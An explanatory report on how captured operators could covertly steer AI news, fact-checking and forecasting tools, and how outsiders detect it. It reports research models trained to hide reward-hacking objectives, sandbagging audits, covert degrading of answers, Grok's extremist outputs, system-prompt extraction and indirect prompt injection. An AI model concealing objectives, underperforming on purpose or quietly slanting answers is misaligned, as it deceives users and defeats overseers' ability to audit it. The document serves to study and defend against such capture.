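# How AI tools for news, fact-checking and forecasting can stay trustworthy if their operator is captured

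## What these tools do and what capture would mean

A sensemaking tool is an AI service that helps the public work out what is true or likely. Some summarise the news, some check claims, and some estimate the probability of future events. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do all three on request. A tool's operator is whoever runs it and can change what users receive, which is usually a company. The company's owners, its employees, the government it answers to, or people who break into its systems might try to use the tool for their own ends, and users might never notice.

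*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of survey respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it specifically for news, but 57% had seen AI-written answers or summaries in a search engine. Among those who used it for news, 72% trusted what they got. Of these users, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than elsewhere. People who use a tool because it is quick are unlikely to audit it themselves.

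### Three everyday uses

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey chapter covering 45 markets, 34% of people who used chatbots for news asked them to summarise it, and 33% asked whether a news source was reliable. The second use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, so some of the people who rely on a chatbot's judgement probably have few alternatives.

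Claim-checking happens mostly in public, on the social network X. A user who doubts a post replies "@grok is this true?", and Grok, xAI's assistant, posts a verdict underneath, usually within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a competing bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. It also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' verdicts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Presumably, someone could also use verdicts this influential to mislead people.

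Forecasting tools are newer to the public. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a tool made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool answered 7% and gave 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. As the forecasts improve, more people will act on them, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future as well as to describe it. If a trusted tool gives a research project a 7% chance of success, the project may struggle to find donors, and a false forecast of 2% would deter them just as effectively.

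### How an answer is made, and where an operator can change it

All three kinds of tool use a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Five layers lie between the user's question and the answer on the screen, and the operator controls all of them.

The deepest layer is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. An operator can retrain a finished model on examples that favour one view, and its answers on related subjects then lean the same way without further instruction. Users see a product name and perhaps a version number, but nothing on the screen shows whether the weights have changed since yesterday, and products under one brand can behave quite differently. *@Grok Is This True?* found that, on a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. Versions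 of Grok that software developers access directly agreed with them more often, at a rate not significantly different from the 64.0% at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A different model, different instructions or different searches could each explain the gap, and an outsider cannot tell which does.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the operator's standing instructions, written in ordinary text, which the model reads before the user's question. One person can edit it in minutes, and the edit applies to every conversation from then on. Adding one sentence that tells the model to treat a defence ministry's casualty figures as authoritative would bias every summary of a war. Most users never see this text. In *The Need for Trustworthy AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders complained that users do not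 know how an AI was trained, what information it has received or what instructions it follows. Researchers had by then uncovered the hidden rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Schneier and Sanders thought the rules largely benign, but noted that they could change at any time.

Retrieval is the step in which the tool searches for and selects documents to base its answer on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes an elaborate version from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then each produce a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. An operator who wanted a lower number could alter the search queries, the filter, the mix of models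 or the last step, and dropping one news agency from the search index might be enough.

At best, the user sees a list of the sources the tool kept, with no trace of those it discarded. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) adds that how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque. Often the user doesn't get a list of sources at all. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026 and found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Even when links are provided, many readers don't click on them. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% always or often clicked through to the original, which means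 that fewer than half of the users did so regularly.

Then the model has to produce words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score *s*, and software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to *e* to the power *s*, then draws one token at random. Suppose that, after "Police clashed with", the model gives "protesters" a probability of 60%, "rioters" 30% and everything else 10%. An operator who adds 1 to the score for "rioters" multiplies its share by *e*, about 2.7. After rescaling so that the total is again 100%, "rioters" stands at about 54% and "protesters" at about 40%. The user sees one word, and it is a word that the untouched model would also have produced three times in ten. A single answer therefore proves nothing. Only many repetitions, or a look at the probabilities themselves, would show the shift. (Engineers usually record these as log probabilities, the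 logarithms of the figures just given.)

The last layer is display and personalisation. Once the text is generated, the operator's software can block it, shorten it, hide a link or replace the answer with a polite refusal. Withholding an answer can serve an operator as well as giving a false one. Schneier and Sanders observed that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, replied that it did not know whether Amazon was a monopoly, but users could easily get it to criticise the other technology giants. Marchal and colleagues describe how developers are also working to tailor answers to each user's profile and history. This has honest uses, but it also means that users don't see each other's answers. An operator could give slanted answers to undecided voters in one region and unslanted ones to anyone who appears to be a journalist or an auditor. Showing different versions of a service to different people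 is known as a split view.

Asking a tool to explain its output does not solve these problems. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which a model's printed step-by-step reasoning is a plausible explanation for an output that was already determined.

### Capture and its four routes

An operator is captured when a party controls it and uses the tool for that party's own ends, against users' interest in the truth. Having an owner or obeying the law is not capture. Capture can happen in four ways.

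An owner has the simplest route, because it can order a change at any layer and pay for the work. Schneier and Sanders asked whether a chatbot's political answers might reflect the politics of the corporation behind it, or of the candidate who had paid it the most. A government can use legislation, licences, contracts or threats, and in some countries it can also forbid the company to disclose this. Scott Alexander, in the July essay on forecasters, expects that if nobody plans how AI systems should form opinions, they will hold the opinions of the companies that make them, the governments that regulate them or whichever mob can frighten the companies.

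An insider is an employee or contractor with the right to edit some part of the system. An insider working alone and in a hurry will probably edit the system prompt, since changing the weights takes a training run that colleagues would notice. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", the German broadcaster DW reported. The fourth route is through an intruder, who breaks in from outside and has to hide from both the operator and the public.

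Whether an investigator can count on the operator's help depends on how the operator was captured. A company that an intruder has broken into wants to find the tampering, and its own records are a good place to look. If the owner ordered the tampering, the company has every reason to withhold those records or rewrite them. A safeguard that depends on the operator's goodwill may therefore work well against insiders and intruders but fail against an owner. It also fails against a government that can compel the operator's silence.

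### Steering, error and planted falsehoods

Steering is a deliberate, undisclosed change that moves answers toward a chosen view. A chatbot that is openly labelled as the voice of a political party is not steering, however one-sided its answers, because its lean is disclosed. Slant is broader and covers any systematic lean, deliberate or not.

If the commuter's summary of the rail strike gives only the employer's side, someone may have arranged that, but it may also be a mistake. Mistakes are common. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%. Professional fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. With this much ordinary disagreement, one odd verdict is weak evidence of capture.

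The lean may instead come from the training data, if the model learned from many more company press releases than union leaflets. Marchal and colleagues list political, cultural, racial and socio-economic biases that researchers have found in model outputs. These biases entered at various stages of development, and not necessarily because anyone intended them. Outsiders may also have planted false pages where the tool's searches will find them, or hidden instructions to the model inside a document, a trick known as indirect prompt injection. Marchal and colleagues imagine a tool that reads a made-up social media story about a company's imminent collapse and reports it as news, which other AI systems then spread. In such a case the operator may have been careless, but nobody has captured it.

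All of these can produce the same paragraph on the commuter's phone. Steering differs in that the operator changed a particular layer on a particular date. Evidence of steering therefore has to come partly from records of what changed, because the answers alone rarely show whether it happened. An operator that discovers an inherited lean that suits it and leaves it in place has not steered by this definition, but its users are no better informed than if it had.

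### Detectable rather than incorruptible

Nobody can make a useful tool incorruptible. News changes daily and models make mistakes, so somebody must be able to correct the tool's answers, and whoever can do that can also distort them. The more modest design goal is that if a captured operator steers the answers, someone outside the operator can detect it soon enough for the discovery to matter, with evidence that others can check.

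That sentence mentions an outsider because capture can come through the owner. What counts as "soon enough" depends on the use. For an election summary, it means before the vote. Nobody will know whether the forecast about respiratory infections was right until 2040, long after donors have made their decisions, so the check has to examine how the tool arrived at its number. Requiring evidence that others can check rules out much of what people now accept as proof. A screenshot of a bad answer is easy to fake, and even a real one may show only an unlucky random sample of the model's output.

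This framing of the question is only a few years old. Lukas Finnveden set out an early version in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Finnveden wanted as many parties as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust to verify an AI's methods. For instance, institutions of different political affiliations could all examine one system, or each could train its own and see whether the results converge. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) described products, including context notes for misleading material anywhere on the web and track records for public figures. It predicted that unreliable sources would attack such ratings and perhaps build competing tools, and it called a method open to audit probably essential.

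Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) comes closest to the design goal. It warns that someone with an agenda could build a tool that passes for a neutral aid, and that a tool which wins trust early may keep that trust whether or not it deserves it (trust lock-in). It proposes that communities should be able to audit a tool's internal processes and measure its behaviour, so that they can settle disputes over which tools to trust by inspecting a record. Forethought hopes this would also make misleading tools less attractive to build.

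Six proposals aim at this goal. The operator could publish the model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and study them. It could make the tool's answers reproducible, so that an outsider with the stated model, inputs and settings can regenerate an answer and compare. Public logs could record each change to the service in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, while secure hardware signs a statement of which software is running. Several independent providers could serve the same public, so that users can compare answers and switch. Testers whose interests oppose the operator's could get access to the tool and look for slant. The law could require operators to disclose changes and admit auditors, and make them liable for what they conceal.

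## Known cases of operators steering answers, and how they came to light

Most documented cases of an operator changing its tool's answers involve xAI's Grok, which caused four public scandals in 2025. Elon Musk owns both xAI and X, so each time people asked whether he had ordered the change. The public evidence does not settle that question for any of the four.

### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critics

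xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and users soon got it to name Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Then the answers changed. According to eWeek, one user put the question again and told Grok to print all the instructions it was following. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits screenshots by a user who posts as Wyatt Walls. The system prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions, as the technology site The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out, so the change came to light only because the model disobeyed.

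Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture added it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. The instruction had been in Grok 3's prompt for about a week at most, because the model was no older than that. The instruction's wording and removal are well established, but the account of the lone employee and the statement about Musk rest on Babuschkin's word. He announced no new safeguard and wrote that the system was working as it should.

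In April, The Decoder asked the question again. Both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify, and rephrasing the question made no difference. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests the company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output probabilities. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Nobody outside xAI has established the cause, and a routine update or new material in the search results might have had the same effect.

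### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On May 14, Grok responded to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the renaming of HBO's streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Aric Toler, a New York Times investigative reporter, documented the pattern that day, and CNBC reproduced it. The problem was obvious because the remarks had so little to do with the questions. If the same claim had appeared only in answers about South African farming, readers might have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

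xAI dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, the company blamed an edit to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, but did not say what had happened to the people responsible. The replies stopped after several hours. The Decoder adds that X appears to have systematically deleted them afterwards, which would leave screenshots and press reports as the main evidence.

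The wording of the May edit is less certain than that of the February one. When users asked, Grok produced an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to work it into answers even when the question was unrelated. But *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that a language model can invent such a text. xAI did not disclose how it had changed the model, and nobody at the company confirmed the instruction, although Babuschkin had confirmed the line that Grok printed in February.

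xAI then promised three things: it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the published versions as mostly technical instructions, with no sign of an attempt to influence content. They therefore shed no light on the May edit, and a published prompt is in any case only what the operator chooses to publish.

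### July 2025: praise for Hitler

In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6, the system prompt instructed the model not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt also instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. Anyone could discover this behavior because the posts were public.

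Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 restored discarded instructions. They remained live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. Engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, removing parts of the system to see which removal made the fault disappear. They blamed three instructions, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI argued that together these made Grok echo whatever extremism was already in a thread. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

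The posts and the shutdown are on public record, but xAI is the only source for the discarded code, the 16 hours and the ablation results. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the outburst to the newer "politically incorrect" line instead. Both texts could have contributed, and separating their effects would require access to the system as it ran that day. Somebody had deliberately changed the bot's tone, but on either account the Nazi content was probably an accident rather than steering toward a chosen view, since it is hard to see what xAI would have gained from "MechaHitler".

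### July 2025: Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 late on July 9, the day after the shutdown. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The product displays a summary of the model's reasoning and a list of its searches, and there it was in plain text. Gizmodo describes a recording by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who had asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The caption read "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts before answering "Israel".

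In *Grok*, the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt, then looked for the cause. Grok readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For another user, Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, the model ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison concluded that the behaviour was probably unintended. He thought the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion.

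xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Here an outsider's tests support the company's account, at least in part. They cannot rule out that somebody trained the habit into the weights. On the available evidence this was slant in the retrieval step, not steering.

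### The rightward shift

A slower change in the same months is better evidence of a deliberate push. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite theme of his (New England Public Media, 2025).

The New York Times tested whether such fixes had a cumulative effect. According to The Decoder, its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's developer access, under different system prompts that xAI had used since May. This isolates the effect of the prompt, though it misses any change to retrieval on X. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a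 third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

The changes are hard to call accidental, because complaints were followed by a new prompt and then by altered answers. They were partly disclosed, since Musk announced some of the fixes on X and xAI published prompts. Whether they count as steering depends on whether a file on GitHub is disclosure to someone who reads a verdict under a post. The measurement was published in early September, about two months after the last prompt it covered.

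### June 2026: silent limits on Claude

Another company used a far more discreet method, though not on news or politics. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that readers found a paragraph in the card about requests for help building frontier AI models. When the system detected such a request, it would deliberately weaken the answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

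Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original paragraph, which lists three methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state as it runs, to push the output in some direction) or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic presented the measure as a way to avoid speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

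Researchers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasons for hiding them at first. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, whereas Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. Flagged requests now go openly to an older model or are refused with a stated reason. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version of the limits altered the model's capabilities while it was running.

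The policy falls outside the definition of steering because Anthropic had disclosed it and it lowered the quality of answers rather than favouring a view. It does show that an operator can pick out requests on one subject and change the answers without any visible sign. A tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have triggered the limit 0.3 times on average, and would then have seen only a somewhat poor answer.

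| Case | Layer | Sign that gave it away | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System prompt | Grok printed the instruction on request | About a week at most |
| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | System prompt | Answers unrelated to the questions | Hours |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | System prompt, through a code update | Extremist posts in public | Hours |
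| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Retrieval; no deliberate change shown | Searches listed on the screen | About two days |
| Rightward shift, May to July 2025 | System prompt | Same questions rerun under old prompts | About two months to measure |
| Limits on AI development help, June 2026 | Prompt, internal state or added weights | Anthropic's own system card | Hours after release |

### What the known cases leave out

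Crude changes were discovered quickly. Discovery usually depended on information the operator could have withheld. xAI could have hidden the list of searches or trained Grok more firmly to keep its prompt secret, and Anthropic could have left the paragraph out. The April softening was the hardest change to notice from the answers alone, and it is the only one whose cause remains unknown.

The known cases are concentrated at xAI, but this does not show that other operators behave better. Most chatbots answer one person in private, while Grok replies in public, where thousands of people can see the same odd answer and compare it with others. Musk also announces some interventions in advance, which gives reporters a reason to look.

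Cases found by accident are weak evidence of how many subtle ones exist. If each subtle case had a 2% chance of being discovered, there could have been 34 of them and still about an even chance that none had been found (0.98 to the power 34 is roughly 0.50). The 2% is made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real figure.

Systematic monitoring does not depend on luck in this way, but the little that exists detects model changes of any kind, not just steering. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses developers use to reach a hosted model, across ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 abrupt shifts that suggested an unannounced change, 34 of them in models with open weights.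 When they asked some of the providers about earlier shifts, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, so all 37 changes may have been routine maintenance. It also covers only services that reveal log probabilities, and it tests developer access rather than the finished products. The best-documented incidents began with edits to the system prompt of the bot on X, and the method would not normally detect such edits.

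## The case for publishing the model

Outsiders uncovered most of the known cases from evidence that xAI or Anthropic could have withheld. An operator that publishes its model permanently gives up part of its power to withhold evidence. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and ask it as many questions as they like. If a new owner later biases the service, people who kept a copy of the earlier version can go on using it and compare it with its replacement.

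Forethought considers openness especially important for tools that track misinformation, where it sees trust lock-in as the main danger. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argued that half the public would suspect even a perfectly fair tool of left-wing bias and the other half would suspect right-wing bias, so somebody should build a separate model and publish all the text used to train it. On this view, an honest operator needs openness as much as its critics do, because it can't answer the accusation of bias any other way.

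Operators can choose how much to publish. The easiest step is to publish the system prompt. Publishing the model's weights goes further, and a few developers also release the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.

### What a published prompt proves

Checking a published system prompt takes no technical skill. If the prompt tells the model to treat one ministry's casualty figures as authoritative, readers can see this without testing the model. A public version history also shows when each line was added. The New York Times needed published prompts to measure Grok's rightward shift.

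A published prompt that looks unbiased proves much less, because the operator may run a different one or add instructions for some users only. Even an honest operator can run the wrong instructions by mistake, as xAI says it did in July 2025, when an update put discarded instructions back into use.

An outsider with developer access can run the published prompt on the same model and compare the answers with the public product's. A large mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but different search results could also cause it. A published prompt is therefore best treated as a specific statement the operator made on a known date, which an insider or a leaked document could contradict.

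### What open weights add: the example of DeepSeek

An outsider with the weights can check for a lean without sampling hundreds of answers. In the earlier example, where a model chose between "protesters" and "rioters", they could read off the probability of each word. They could also run the model without the operator's prompt, search and display software to see how it behaves on its own.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Users soon found that DeepSeek's app would not discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, Zeyi Yang (2025) compared the app with a copy of the model hosted by an American company and another on a Wired computer. The most obvious censorship occurred only in the app. A subtler bias remained in the other two copies, so it had to come from training.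 If the model had been closed, nobody outside the company could have separated the app's censorship from the bias in the model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American reference models did. The center, as an American agency, has an interest in that result, but anyone who doubts it can download the same weights and test the models with their own questions.

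Outsiders have also tried to remove the slant. In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. The company had experts list about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. It reported that the new version answered questions on these topics freely and reasoned as well as the original.

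The repair was incomplete. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). The uncompressed model showed no censorship, but a compressed copy again gave refusals that matched the Chinese government's line. People often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, so some users may have got the slant they thought they had avoided. Perplexity also chose the topics and the answers, so users of R1 1776 rely on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's. But both models' weights are public, so a sceptic can run both and compare their answers.

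### Training data, code and the stages in between

Outsiders can use a model's weights to see how it behaves, but not how it came to behave that way. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), most developers who call their models open release only the weights and reveal little about the training data beyond its size. Developers who disclose more call their models "fully open". Two of the best known of these models are Olmo, from the American research institute Ai2, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

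*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what a full release contains. Besides the final weights, Ai2 published the text used at each stage of training, the larger pools it drew that text from, the code, the training logs and intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints).

Checkpoints can help investigators distinguish steering from inherited slant, which can produce the same paragraph, as the first section explained. Suppose the finished model describes strikes mainly in employers' terms. An investigator can put the same questions to the checkpoint from before the model learned to chat, and to those from each later stage. If the slant is there from the start, it probably came from the web text the model was first trained on. If it first appears after the developer trained the model on preferred answers, the investigator can search that dataset for the examples responsible.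 This narrows the search to one stage and one set of files, though it doesn't reveal anyone's intentions.

In principle, a sceptic could repeat the training. The main run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million. A government or a rival company could afford that, but most newspapers could not.

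#### Tracing an answer to its sources

Ai2 also offers a check that takes far fewer resources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For an earlier Olmo model, the data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, so the tool can't scan it all for every answer.

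Instead it uses an index, prepared in advance, that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, the tool checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase and repeats. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The tool runs this search from every token in the answer to find the longest exact matches.

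The tool then discards uninformative matches such as "at the end of the day", which appears on millions of pages. For each matching passage, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens. It keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words, up to a limit of one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they fit the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

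A journalist who suspects that a summary has borrowed a company's language could use this to find the press release. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and isn't evidence for it. When they had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the top document from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

Rewording also defeats exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first roughly 30 to 45 percentage points less often than another method did. It would presumably also miss the source when a model paraphrases a press release. And if the strike began this morning, the training data contains nothing about it, so the tool must have got its facts through retrieval.

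Anyone can look at the documents Olmo 3 was trained on, but often nobody can say which of them produced a particular answer. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement therefore goes too far in promising "full traceability back to training data".

#### Apertus and controversial questions

The Swiss release is more useful for seeing how developers decide what a model should say about disputed subjects. The team wrote a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, then surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. On average, 97.3% of those who gave a non-neutral answer agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. Few people object to "preventing harm", so the figure is weak evidence of how respondents would want a chatbot to handle a particular referendum.

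The team gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it use the charter to grade possible answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9. The team then trained Apertus toward the answers with higher grades.

Because the Apertus team released its data, code and checkpoints, a critic can investigate whether Qwen's slant carried over into Apertus's answers about, for example, Taiwan. With a closed model, the critic would not have known there was anything to investigate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also published a recommended system prompt that summarises the charter, although anyone who hosts Apertus can replace it.

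The Apertus team also chose a training method that strongly suppresses word-for-word recall, so that the model reproduces less of its training data. This makes its answers harder to trace to that data, because a tool that depends on exact matches would probably find fewer long ones.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Having a model's weights does not guarantee finding what is hidden in them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this with a blind experiment. They trained a model to exploit the known flaws of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The model gave answers that such graders overrate, even when those answers served the user badly, and did not disclose this when asked. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing the objective or how the model had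 acquired it.

Three of the teams received the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, roughly as a customer of a hosted service can, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included examining the model's internal activity, testing it with unusual inputs and searching the training data. This is the best single piece of evidence for full openness, but four teams are a very small sample. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

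In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually does not disclose. Some of the models behave much as a captor might want. One subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another casts doubt on AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. A third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, which is a small split view built into the weights.

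The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a second model write many varied fragments of text, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than this overall, but sometimes made a large difference. With one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, conversation succeeded in 1 run out of 16. A tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable topics raised that to 8, and another that describes the activity in plain language raised it to 14. Sheshadri and colleagues class the best tool as "black-box" because it doesn't look inside the model, but it requires removing the chat format, which anyone with the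 weights can do freely and a public chat window doesn't normally allow.

On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a stronger investigator might do better. But each model had been deliberately trained to have one narrow behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may be easier to find than a lean that develops more diffusely.

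They also cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after retraining. The agent identified the subject of the retraining significantly more accurately than agents that only asked questions. This supports the advocates' point about keeping copies, because the comparison requires both the old and the new weights.

Auditors can also flag models that are hiding nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities during tests. After up to 160 hours with full access to the models' internals, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one that was concealing its abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. When the rules also allowed retraining, the team classified two correctly.

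Concealed ability is a different problem from a political lean, and one team's results can't give a reliable error rate. But if experts with this much access can wrongly flag three models that weren't concealing ability, members of the public will make similar mistakes, and a captured operator could cite those false alarms to dismiss a real one. Inspection can find a hidden lean, but it can't guarantee that a model has none.

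### The copy that people actually use

Most people will never download a model and will instead use an app whose operator decides which model answers. An operator can publish one set of weights and serve another, and a hosting company can retrain a respected model and keep its name. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted AI and found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider on their own. Reproducible answers and attestation (signed statements from secure hardware about the software it is running) aim to let customers check what they are being served, but both need the provider's help to some degree.

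Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal how a tool retrieves documents, and open models depend heavily on retrieval. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1, Apertus and Qwen 3 each scored between 30% and 34% on PopQA, a test of factual recall that includes many obscure subjects. A news tool built on any of them would have to take most of its facts from documents that somebody else selected.

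Advocates answer that people who care can run the whole tool themselves, as the Basel news site Bajour does. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour runs Apertus on local hardware to prepare political news for its daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. "With Apertus, we know what we're building on," said Samuel Hufschmid, an editor there. Bajour controls the prompt and the searches as well as the model, so a captor would have to get inside the newsroom to tamper with the tool. Readers still have to trust Bajour, as they did before.

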